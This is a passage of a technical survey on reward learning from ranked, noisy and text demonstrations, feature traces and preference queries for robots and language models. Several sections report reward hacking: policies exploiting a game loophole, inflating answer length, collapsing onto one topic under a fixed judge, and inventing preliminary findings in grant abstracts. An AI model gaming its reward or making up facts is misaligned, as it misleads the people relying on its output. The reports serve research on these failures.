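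The robot results were similar. On Half-Cheetah, the worst demonstrations covered at most 12.5 units of distance, and the T-REX policy covered 46.9. With better demonstrations, the best demonstration covered 89.9 and T-REX covered 143.4, while a policy trained on the true reward covered 199.1. But on the ant, with the better of two sets of demonstrations, T-REX covered 7.3 and the best demonstration covered 54.6. The policies also received the simulator's penalty for large joint forces, so part of the reward was hand-written.

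Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, explain why rankings are informative. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison excludes all the weights on one side of a plane. A random comparison halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven random comparisons would exclude about 99% of them. Real comparisons are not random, and those between similar demonstrations probably exclude much less.

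A ranking shows which trajectories are better but not by how much. In *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) also estimate this gap, which they assume is proportional to the difference between the policies that produced the trajectories. They report a correlation of up to 0.99 between learned and true rewards.

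### Rankings made by adding noise

In the same work, Brown, Goo and Niekum introduced D-REX, which needs no human ranking. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then runs the policy with increasing noise by replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks the noisier runs lower and uses the T-REX loss to learn a reward from this ranking. For the two simulated robots, the researchers started from a single demonstration and ran the policy five times at each of 20 noise levels.

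D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. On Half-Cheetah, it scored 973, while the best demonstration scored 188. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. In Q\*bert, it again exploited a known loophole. GAIL did better than D-REX on the hopping robot. These scores are the best of three training runs.

D-REX assumes that more noise always means worse performance. Brown, Goo and Niekum checked this and found it nearly true in all nine tasks, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that it may fail in more complex ones. The assumption clearly fails when the demonstrator makes a habitual mistake. Without noise, a copy of the driver who always takes the long road never takes the short one. If half of its choices are random, it takes the short road a quarter of the time, yet D-REX ranks these noisier runs below the runs without noise.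 The network might therefore learn that the short road is bad. But the noise also causes wrong turns that make trips longer, so the network might instead learn that long trips are bad.

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) proposes SSRR, a method that runs AIRL on the poor demonstrations to get a first reward and a policy. It adds different amounts of noise to the policy and scores the noisy runs with the first reward. It then fits an S-shaped curve to these scores as a function of the noise level and trains a new reward to match the curve. The curve smooths out erratic outputs of the first reward, and a variant of AIRL called Noisy-AIRL makes that reward more reliable on noisy behaviour. Unlike D-REX, SSRR estimates how much worse the policy performs at each noise level.

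These estimates come from AIRL's reward, which is least reliable on behaviour unlike the demonstrations. According to Li and colleagues, a 2021 study by Cui and colleagues found that SSRR outperforms its demonstrators mainly because it makes the reward fall as noise increases, not because of the curve's exact shape. SSRR therefore relies on the same assumption as D-REX, that more noise makes behaviour worse, which is wrong whenever a random action would correct the demonstrator's habit.

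## Does the method work when the demonstrations are text?

Researchers had applied adversarial reward learning to small language models by 2018, and they now use it to train much larger ones. The policy is a language model, and the demonstrations are answers or chains of reasoning from people or from a stronger model. A second model, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's output. As with driving, the motive is that people can often write a good answer without being able to write a formula that scores one.

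### Text as states and actions

*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) describes text generation in reinforcement learning terms. A state is the text so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The dynamics append the token to the text, so choosing "is" after "The color of the sky" leads to "The color of the sky is". Because these dynamics are known, the learner can generate any number of answers without a robot or a simulator. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train a language model on expert answers, amounts to copying the expert's policy directly.

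Some of AIRL's theory carries over to text. Appending a token has only one possible result, so the maximum-entropy formula for whole trajectories is exact. But the theorem that AIRL recovers the reward requires decomposable dynamics, and text is far from meeting that condition. States are linked when they share a predecessor, and each text has only one, the same text without its last token. "The sky is blue" is linked to "The sky is grey", but not to "The sky is" or to any text that begins differently. A learned reward could add 1 to "The sky is" and subtract 1 from every possible continuation without changing any answer's total, so demonstrations alone can't determine which token should be rewarded or penalized.

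Transfer also means something different for text. For robots, it meant training a new policy after the dynamics had changed. In text generation, the dynamics are the rule for appending tokens, which never changes, so shaping does no harm, at least until the model uses tools or talks with people whose replies it can't predict. Instead, the questions, the subject or the model being trained may change. Whether a reward still works then depends on how well the discriminator generalises, which AIRL's theorems don't cover. In their review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) also stress that reinforcement learning for language models differs from conventional tasks.

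Most of these methods also replace AIRL's structured discriminator with an ordinary classifier, as GAIL does, although a language model could easily supply the action probabilities that AIRL's discriminator needs. Once the policy matches the experts, such a classifier no longer contains a reward.

### R-AIRL: a reward for each step of reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration*, wanted to reward the steps of an argument as well as its conclusion. Their method, which they later named R-AIRL, takes from AIRL the reward log D − log(1 − D) but not the separate reward and shaping networks. The discriminator is a language model with a new last layer that outputs a score for each token. The revised version of the method works as follows:

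1. For the first 250 steps, only the discriminator trains. The policy writes answers but doesn't change, so it never learns from an untrained classifier.
2. The program compares the final answer in each of the policy's attempts with the expert's. Attempts that agree join the expert traces as positive examples, and the others become negative examples.
3. The program adds corrupted expert traces to the negatives. In arithmetic, it flips an operator, alters a number, or swaps the final answer with an intermediate one. For multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT writes plausible reasoning that leads to each wrong option.
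4. After the warm-up, the discriminator gets three updates, partly on stored examples from the last 50 batches. The policy then gets one update, with its rewards scaled relative to other attempts at the same question. This repeats 400 times.

A corrupted trace differs from the expert's only in the mistake, so the discriminator can't succeed by recognising style. The sorting in the second step matters more, because it adds a source of supervision beyond the demonstrations. If a question has one correct answer, checking for agreement with the expert is the same test an automatic verifier would apply. Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as learning from demonstrations only, but its accuracy depends heavily on this check. A model with 3 billion parameters solved 56% of a set of school maths problems with the check and 31% without it. The correlation between reward and correctness was 0.18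 without the check, 0.47 with it, and 0.54 once the researchers added the corrupted traces.

The table gives the percentage of questions that two larger models answered correctly. The question sets cover school maths (GSM8K), hard questions with ten options (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason). "Sparse" and "dense" refer to how often the policy receives a reward along the trace. The dense version gives one for every token.

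| Model and task | Supervised fine-tuning | R-AIRL, sparse | R-AIRL, dense | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 70.1 | 85.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 48.1 | 48.5 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MedReason | 65.4 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 80.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 43.3 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MedReason | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.7 | 82.8 |

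With a third model, Qwen3-4B, the sparse version beat supervised fine-tuning on all three tasks. The large gains were all in school maths, and a verifier did better in every case. The dense rewards, which were the original aim, made training less stable, and in some runs the learned reward rose while accuracy did not.

Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the rewards show where an argument goes wrong. They took correct solutions, planted one error in each, and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With dense rewards, the drop was within seven tokens of the error in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 32% by chance. But the planted errors were flipped operators and altered numbers, much like the corrupted traces the discriminator had trained on, so other kinds of reasoning errors may be harder to locate.

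### RARO: comparing two answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use expert answers without any reasoning. Their starting point is the maximum-entropy model with one addition:

P(answer) = π_ref(answer) · exp(reward/β) / Z

Here π_ref is the model before training, and β sets how closely the policy must stay to it. The reward's gradient is again an average over the expert's answers minus an average over the policy's.

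A critic that classifies one answer at a time fits this derivation but trains poorly. As the policy improves, the critic can only guess, and the policy's rewards become noise. To avoid this, RARO gives the critic two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the policy. The critic writes out its reasoning, then picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. On the maths tasks it gets a reward of 1 for a correct pick, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a wrong pick, so a tie has the higher expected reward when the chance of a correct pick is below 55%. The policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

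Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks: Countdown, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24; DeepMath, a varied set of maths problems; and poetry writing. For poetry, GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each of about 40,000 published poems and later judged whether the model's poem or the original was better. The table shows accuracy for Countdown and DeepMath, and the percentage of wins for poetry.

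| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | – |

RARO has no explicit check for a matching answer. But DeepMath problems have one correct answer, so the critic can rely partly on whether the policy's answer matches the demonstration's. Poetry is a better test of learning from demonstrations alone, although the result depends on a single model's judgment of the poems.

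Several measures keep the training stable. One language model serves as both policy and critic, and half of the critic's comparisons come from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without that store, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks that the critic had forgotten, and accuracy on DeepMath with the smallest model fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. Without written reasoning, the critic declared a tie every time and accuracy was 35.9%. Accuracy was 36.9% without the pairwise comparison and 38.6% without the tie option. Even with these measures, the rewards oscillated on poetry. Each training step took 15% to 32% longer than with a verifier, and Countdown also needed more steps.

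### How much can the discriminator learn from answers?

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model to fix bugs, using 22,000 fixes by human programmers. When the discriminator supplied the only reward, the model learned to make small edits, as people do, but its fixes were not correct more often. Small edits are easy to recognize in the demonstrations, but judging whether code is correct requires understanding it. The researchers therefore multiplied the discriminator's output by 1 if the code passed its tests and by 0 if it didn't. This raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small.

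Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, found that a larger discriminator can learn correctness too. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to multiply four-digit numbers. It reached 86.1% with a discriminator of the same size and 94.9% with one of 4 billion parameters, compared with 93.8% when trained with a verifier and 0.5% after supervised fine-tuning on the same answers. In a coding version of Countdown, the policy reached 71.8% with a discriminator of its own size and 87.8% with one of 32 billion parameters, slightly above the 85.8% it reached with a verifier.

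On these two tasks, the discriminator's prompt helped by describing the multiplication references as exact products and listing the rules for a valid Countdown solution. The discriminator still had to work out whether each answer fitted the description. The prompt contained no such hint on a third task, deriving a molecule's chemical formula. The largest discriminator gave 81.6% on that task, compared with 67.9% for the verifier. But supervised fine-tuning reached 94.5%, so the task hardly needed a learned reward.

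### Can the policy game the reward?

A discriminator can use any difference between the demonstrations and the policy's output, including irrelevant ones. When Damani and colleagues trained one on the full text of human and generated stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories alternately grew longer and shorter. Short descriptions of plot, style and tone worked better as input. Sun and van der Schaar had already attributed the failure of simple versions of the idea to reward hacking, in which a policy scores highly without doing what people want. To avoid this, they took the positive examples from a model after supervised fine-tuning and the negatives from the same model before it, rather than comparing expert answers with a model's.

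Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, went back to hand-chosen features, which makes such failures easy to see. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another model, the mix of topics, and the length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products. In one run, they froze the discriminator after fitting it and used it as the reward to train a fine-tuned model. The weight on length was positive, and the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the policy's answers nearly always received a higher reward than the expert's. A language-model judge preferred the policy's answers to those of the original model 58.1% of the time, compared with 85.8% when the discriminator was updated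 during training. Without the length feature, the frozen discriminator did almost as well as the updated one.

Bou and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fixed judge of scientific abstracts. They told it that the real abstracts were biomedical and gave it a real one to compare with each generated abstract. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a discriminator that kept training, nearly all the generated abstracts became biomedical and their variety recovered.

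Continued training removes shortcuts that separate the policy from the demonstrations, but it can't penalise a fault that makes the two look more alike. In another experiment, Bou and colleagues trained a model to write grant abstracts from titles alone. Biomedical researchers mistook the real abstract for the generated one in 55% of comparisons, close to chance. The model had learned to cite preliminary findings, as real applicants do, but it received only a title, so it must have made them up.

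### Is the reward reused?

Fanconi and colleagues come closest to reusing a learned reward. They used rewards trained with two other models on the three tasks to choose the best of 16 answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. This raised accuracy in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points. Cai and colleagues used their critic to judge knockout tournaments between answers. With 16 answers per problem, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%.

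Choosing among finished answers is an easier test than retraining, because the model that wrote them isn't being trained to raise the score. PARED's frozen run is closer to retraining, and it failed when length was among the features. But it used the discriminator from the start of training, so it doesn't show how a final one would do. Wiliński and colleagues also describe 2024 work in which Joselowitz and colleagues used a non-adversarial method to recover rewards from already aligned models, then trained policies on those rewards. For the adversarial methods, the evidence is mostly that the reward can train the one policy it was learned alongside. Bou and colleagues note that users can discard the discriminator after training.

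### How many demonstrations?

| Source | Demonstrations per task | Who supplied the answers | Other supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanconi and colleagues | about 7,000 (medical questions) | ChatGPT | Agreement with the expert's final answer |
| Cai and colleagues | 40,000 to 131,000 | GPT-5, a maths dataset, poets | None during training |
| Damani and colleagues | 15,000 to 25,000 | People, or a language model | Tests or a judge model |
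| Bou and colleagues | 5,000 to 20,000 | Exact calculation, GPT-5.5, a chemistry dataset, scientists | Hints in two of the discriminator's prompts |
| Wiliński and colleagues | 500 or 4,000 | GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek-V3.2 | Chosen features and another model's scores |

These numbers are far above the 50 demonstrations that Fu and colleagues gave AIRL for each robot, but those 50 all show the same task, while each text demonstration usually answers a different question. Verifiers also helped prepare some of the data. Cai and colleagues discarded Countdown problems that GPT-5 couldn't solve, and Bou and colleagues kept only solutions that passed a program's checks.

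PARED needed the fewest demonstrations, partly because someone had already chosen the eight relevant numbers. With 500 demonstrations, the judge preferred its answers to the original model's about 65% of the time, compared with 58% for supervised fine-tuning.

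## Can people teach the missing features directly?

PARED's designers chose every feature in advance, but the person using a robot could instead teach it a feature that turns out to be missing.

Bobu and colleagues developed this idea for a robot arm in their 2021 paper on feature expansive reward learning (FERL). They argue that demonstrations are an inefficient way to teach a new feature because each one has to convey both what matters to the person and how much it matters compared with everything else. If someone guides the cup round the laptop, upright and low over the table, the robot has to learn from this path that distance from the laptop matters, and also how much extra travel the person would accept to keep that distance. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that the same path would also fit someone who likes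 curved paths. Demonstrations also rarely enter the states that people avoid.

The robot should therefore ask about the missing feature alone. In a *feature trace*, the person guides the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, they start with the cup directly above it and move the cup away until they are comfortable with the distance. The next trace goes in another direction or starts at another height. A trace doesn't have to accomplish the task, so the person can ignore everything except the laptop. Asking people to rate each state with a number would be more direct, but their ratings are unreliable and the robot would need a very large number of them.

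### How FERL learns a feature

FERL starts with a robot that already has some features and is carrying out its task. It then works as follows:

1. The person corrects the robot, for example by pushing the arm as it carries the cup over the laptop. The robot checks whether its features can explain the push.
2. If they can't, the robot stops and asks for a number of feature traces, ten in most of the experiments.
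3. The robot trains a small neural network on pairs of states from the traces. The network takes in a state and outputs the value of the new feature.
4. The robot adds this feature to its list with a weight of zero.
5. The robot goes back to the original push, uses it to update the weights, and plans a new path.

The check in step 1 uses β, which measures how consistent a person's behaviour is with the reward model. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the real one. If the real push was much harder than necessary, β is low. Suppose the robot's only known features are height and whether the cup is upright. A sideways push away from the laptop changes neither, so the smallest equivalent push is no push, and the robot concludes that a feature is missing. This check can fail in the same way as the earlier experiment in which people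 kept the cup away from their own bodies. If the push changes a known feature efficiently, the robot will attribute the push to that feature and never ask for traces.

For step 3, FERL models how likely it is that state s has a higher feature value than state s':

P(s above s') = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s')))

Here φ is the network's output. The formula is T-REX's, applied to the values of one feature in two states instead of the total rewards of two trajectories. Training again minimises −log P. Within a trace, every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. The formula allows for some noise, so an unsteady hand during a trace has little effect on training.

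These pairs only order the states within a single trace. The feature's values could fall from 5 to 3 along one trace and from 2 to 0 along another. Both orders would be right, but the feature would be stronger at the end of the first trace, far from the laptop, than at the start of the second, directly above it. FERL therefore also pairs the starting states of any two traces, and their final states, and treats each pair as a tie. The loss for a tie is lowest when P is 0.5.

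A trace of 39 states, the average in the 2021 paper, contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, so ten such traces contain 7,410. The ten starting states form 45 ties and the ten final states another 45, which makes 90. To keep the ordered pairs from swamping the ties, the researchers used five copies of each tie and gave ties ten times the weight. The 7,410 pairs all come from 390 states, many of them close together, so they contain much less information than 7,410 separate answers would. (The 2022 paper gives an average of 31 states for the same experiments, which would mean 4,650 pairs.)

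Step 5 is a one-example version of the maximum-entropy rule for matching feature totals. The push bends the planned path into a corrected one, and the robot compares the two. Treating the weights as penalties, the update is

new weight = old weight − α × (feature total on corrected path − feature total on planned path)

where α is the step size. If the push lowers the laptop feature's total from 0.9 to 0.2 and α is 1, the penalty rises from 0 to 0.7. The robot changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, because earlier research found that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time.

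### Traces against demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues tested FERL on a real robot arm with seven joints. The network's input was 27 numbers giving the positions of the joints and of the objects in the scene. Someone who knew the algorithm gave the traces. The researchers then compared each learned feature with the intended one in 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to learn the table-distance feature and the laptop feature. A feature that penalised passing over either of two objects, and to a lesser extent between them, needed more traces, and even then the network learned only its general shape.

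In each of three tasks, the true reward depended equally on two features, and the robot knew only one of them. The missing feature was the distance from the laptop, the table or a person. The robot also knew a feature that had no effect on the reward, which tested whether it could learn to ignore that feature. The comparison was a maximum-entropy method with a neural reward, which also received the known features and was trained on up to ten demonstrations. The researchers chose demonstrations that were as informative as possible. The demonstrations averaged 61 states, so this method had more data points than FERL.

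FERL's reward was closer to the true reward than the comparison method's at every amount of data. FERL's error fell steadily as the number of traces grew, while the comparison method's error showed no such trend and depended heavily on which demonstrations it received. Paths planned with FERL's reward also scored better on the true reward.

The comparison method trained its reward against paths from a motion planner, whereas AIRL would have used paths from the learner's own trial and error. So the experiment shows that traces beat one way of learning a reward from ten demonstrations, but not how AIRL would have done. The two approaches could also be combined, because FERL's features can go into any method that accepts features, and AIRL's reward in the robot experiments was a weighted sum of its inputs. Bobu and colleagues did not try this.

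### Can people who don't know the algorithm do it?

Because of the pandemic, Bobu and colleagues ran their user study in a simulator, where twelve people with technical backgrounds dragged the arm with a mouse. Participants watched a video, read a manual with examples of good and bad traces, and practised on one feature for ten minutes with feedback. They then gave ten traces for each of three other features. The researchers described each feature and showed participants a 3D picture of it before they began.

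The participants' features were much closer to the experts' than to an untrained network's. The difference between participants and experts was not statistically significant, though with twelve people this doesn't show that they were equally good. When the researchers combined these features with an expert's corrections, the resulting rewards were still better than those of the comparison method, which had expert demonstrations on the real arm. Several participants complained that they knew which traces to give but had trouble giving them with a mouse. Participants who taught all three features better than average were more confident that the robot had understood, even before they saw the results.

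The 2022 paper extends FERL to a robot that starts with no features. The person teaches every feature with traces and then gives a few demonstrations, from which the robot learns the weights. The true reward depended on one, two or three features. With three features, FERL received up to 30 traces and 3 demonstrations (about 1,100 states), and the comparison method received up to 30 demonstrations (about 1,900 states).

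When only the distance from the table mattered, the comparison method eventually learned a good reward and produced paths as good as FERL's. With two or three features, FERL produced better rewards and paths, provided an expert had taught the features. With features taught by the twelve participants, FERL had no reliable advantage. Imperfect teaching had still helped when one feature was missing, but the errors in several features seem to add up. The comparison favored the other method, which again had expert demonstrations from the real arm. Still, a badly taught feature could make a reward worse. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could check whether a new feature really explains the person's input, or show it to the person for approval.

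### Teaching by similarity

FERL requires people to break down what they care about into separate features. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by showing a person three robot trajectories and asking which two are most alike. If someone cares about the laptop and the table, two low paths that pass the laptop on opposite sides will seem alike to them, even though the arm's positions are very different.

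A network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and training moves similar trajectories closer together. For a trajectory A, a similar one B and a different one C, the loss is

max(d(A,B) − d(A,C) + margin, 0)

where d is the squared distance between the lists. Suppose the margin is 1, d(A,B) is 4 and d(A,C) is 1. The loss is then 4, and it reaches zero once A is closer to B than to C by at least the margin. The robot then learns each person's reward on top of these numbers, from their choices between pairs of trajectories. The numbers have no names, unlike FERL's features, but one set can serve many people who want different things.

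In simulation, each trajectory of the arm consisted of 2,037 numbers. With 100 answers, the method did no better than existing methods, but with 1,000 it predicted both the true features and new preferences better than the alternatives. Networks that had first learned from ordinary preference questions were often worse than untrained ones. Bobu and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned features that merely correlated with the preferences in the training data.

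Ten people, most of them with a technical background, then answered 100 similarity questions each. A representation trained on their pooled answers predicted the true features about twice as well as an untrained network. It worked about as well for a person whose answers the researchers had left out, so different people could share the work of answering. But the benefit was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants changed their judgements when they looked at the scene from another angle, and some couldn't decide between two trajectories that were alike in different ways. In the second case, the answer depends on how much each feature matters to the person, which teaching features separately was supposed to avoid.

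### Point clouds and camera images

FERL and SIRL both assume that the robot knows where every object is. Real robots have to work this out from sensors, which produce far more numbers, and ten traces would not be enough to train a network on them. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) taught each concept in two stages. First, a small network learns a concept such as "near" or "upright" from a person's yes-or-no answers in a simulator, which knows the position and size of every object. That network then labels 80,000 simulated scenes, and a larger network learns the concept from the labelled scenes, each given as a point cloud, the set of 3D points that a depth camera records.

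With 500 answers, the larger network classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly for most of the nine concepts. A network trained on point clouds using only the answers did no better than chance on the six concepts that depend on an object's shape, such as which side of a mug is the front. An expert can give 500 answers in about ten minutes, but the answers in the experiments came from a program. The method tolerated random errors in up to about 10% of them, but people's mistakes may not be random.

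*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies a method called RAPL to ordinary camera images. A person ranks three videos of the robot by preference, and RAPL takes this to mean that the best video is more like the second than like the worst. It uses these rankings to adjust an image network already trained on other pictures. The reward is then how closely the robot's video matches a video of preferred behaviour, as measured by the adjusted network. The rankings in the 2023 experiments came from a simulated person.

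Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, repeated the test with a real robot arm and 20 real rankings per task. They used the learned reward to generate 200 artificial rankings and retrained the robot's policy on them. The person whose preferences the robot was learning then judged its behaviour in 15 arrangements of each task. The table shows the share that person found acceptable.

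| Task | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | Ordinary reward network, 20 rankings | Ordinary reward network, 60 rankings | 100 rankings used directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hold a fork by its handle and place it gently | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Hold a bag of crisps by its edge | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so the gaps between the better methods mean little. But the gain over an ordinary reward network with the same 20 rankings is large in every task. This gain matters because people's answers are slow to collect on real robots, where 200 rankings for one task took about a day. In the crisps task, a method that learned its image features from videos without any rankings scored 0.6, so the person's answers may have added little there.

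RAPL also no longer learns the features separately from the trade-offs between them, as FERL does. The rankings reflect what the person prefers overall, so the network learns both together and may not suit someone with other preferences.

### What people may be unable to teach

When a person pulls the cup away from the laptop, the arm's elbow and wrist move too, and a network could wrongly use the elbow's position as the feature. Bobu and colleagues found that this happened often when they described the arm to the network with a full set of 97 numbers. Using only 36 numbers, for the joint positions and the gripper's orientation, still led it to learn some features badly. For the main results, they therefore gave each network only positions or only orientations, whichever suited the feature, and someone had to know which to use. An automatic test chose correctly about 85% of the time, and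 learning got worse when it chose wrongly.

The network learned the feature for two objects only roughly from 27 inputs, but in fine detail when the researchers cut the input to the nine numbers that mattered. In the point-cloud work, the learner used a person's answers to three simple questions, such as whether the size of the objects matters, to choose which inputs to drop, and it learned all nine concepts considerably faster. The traces also have to vary. If the laptop never moves during teaching, the learner can't tell whether the feature is distance from the laptop or distance from one spot on the table, so the researchers gave traces with the laptop in several places.

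**Features without a clear direction.** Bobu and colleagues name comfort as a feature that people may know they want but not know how to teach. To trace it, someone would have to put the arm in a very uncomfortable state and then make it steadily more comfortable. Comfort may also depend on the arm's speed, which a network that sees only positions can't represent. Strict limits are also awkward to teach, because a forbidden zone has one sharp edge, while every pair in a trace pushes the network towards a value that falls at each step. For features with no steady path from high to low, people can label the start and end of a trace with percentages, as the expert did for the two objects, but this makes teaching harder.

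FERL assumes that someone who has just corrected the robot knows what they were correcting. This seems reasonable, but the user study didn't test it, because the researchers told participants which feature to teach. Participants in the similarity study were also told in advance that the table and the laptop mattered. Bobu and colleagues admit that they had almost "engineered" these participants' idea of the task. In 2026, Merker and colleagues still told their participants the four objectives of the coffee task before asking them anything.

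A push is also ambiguous to the robot, because moving the arm away from the laptop may change the arm's height and path length too. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes that people move the objects instead of changing the robot's path. If someone slides the laptop out of the way, nothing else has changed, so the correction must be about the laptop.

Mistakes of this kind can accumulate when a robot keeps adding features. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people repeatedly corrected a simulated arm, in words and with demonstrations, as its surroundings changed. The comparison methods got worse as they collected irrelevant features, while the paper's own method maintained its performance. However, participants saw the robot's path next to one that was optimal for the true reward, so they could look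 for the difference.

Outside a laboratory, nobody has the correct path to compare with. The version of FERL that starts with no features requires the person to name every relevant feature up front. This brings back the problem of hand-written lists, although the person no longer has to write formulas. The version that learns from corrections needs only one feature at a time, but it learns about the laptop only if someone was watching when the arm came too close to it. If the arm has always taken another route, the person has nothing to correct, and the robot would have to notice the gap and ask.

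## Can the learner work out what to ask?

The simplest question a robot can ask someone is which of two pieces of its behaviour is better. This is a *preference query*, and unlike a ranking of finished demonstrations, it lets the learner choose what the person compares. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled such queries up to deep reinforcement learning. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

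1. The policy acts in the environment and improves on the current learned reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which is better, or that they are equally good.
3. A neural network fits a reward to all the answers so far, using the formula that T-REX later applied to ranked demonstrations.

The formula also assumes that 10% of answers are random. Otherwise a single careless click on an easy question could distort the reward.

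With 700 answers from people, the policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. On seven Atari games, the agent learned a lot from 5,500 answers in most games but matched agents trained on the true score in only some. People needed three to five seconds per answer, so 5,500 answers took about five hours of human time. The method also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips from 900 answers, in less than an hour. A reward for backflips would be hard to write by hand, and a person could not easily demonstrate them because the robot's body is so different from a human's.

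The learner needed new answers throughout training. When it asked all its questions at the start, the network learned only part of the reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

### Adding demonstrations

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations with comparisons. A policy was first trained to imitate an expert player, then its behaviour was compared and it was trained further on the learned reward. Demonstrations lead the agent to parts of a game that random play is unlikely to reach, and comparisons can take it beyond the expert's level.

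With about 1,000 comparisons, the agent beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, and in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the agent made no progress without them. In some runs, the program paired clips of the agent's early behaviour with clips from the demonstrations and automatically marked the demonstration as better. This resembles GAIL's assumption that the demonstrator's behaviour is always the target. The automatic labels helped in the three games that need the most exploration but hurt in Breakout, where the expert played poorly.

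Most of these answers came from a program that knew the game's score. Real people did clearly worse in three games, partly because they tried to encourage exploration. They preferred clips in which the agent moved in particular directions, and the agent ended up repeating those movements pointlessly.

Ibarz and colleagues also ran a retraining test, like the one AIRL's rewards failed in the maze. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learned reward kept rising while the true score collapsed. During normal training, a person would see such behaviour in the next clips and mark it as bad.

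Ibarz and colleagues estimate that preferences provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A person who takes three to five seconds per answer can give roughly 700 to 1,200 answers per hour, and many of them provide less than a bit.

### What an answer is worth

The learner can estimate how much an answer will reveal before asking. Suppose it considers two rewards equally likely. Under the first, the person would choose clip A with probability 0.9. Under the second, the probability is 0.5. If the person chooses A, the probability of the first reward rises from 0.5 to 0.64, and if they choose B, it falls to 0.17. The expected information is

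H(average of the probabilities) − average of H(each probability)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures, in bits, how uncertain a choice with probability p is. The average probability of choosing A is 0.7, and H(0.7) is 0.88. Under the separate rewards, the uncertainty is 0.47 and 1, which average 0.73. The difference is about 0.15 bits. The 0.73 bits are noise in the person's choice, which would remain even if the learner already knew the reward.

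| Chance of choosing A, first reward | Chance of choosing A, second reward | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |

The learner gains no information from a question if all the candidate rewards predict the same answer, however confident that prediction is. The best questions would be easy for a person to answer under each reward, but the answer would depend on the reward. In practice, the learner keeps many candidate rewards, computes how much information it expects to gain from asking about each of many pairs of trajectories, and asks about the best pair.

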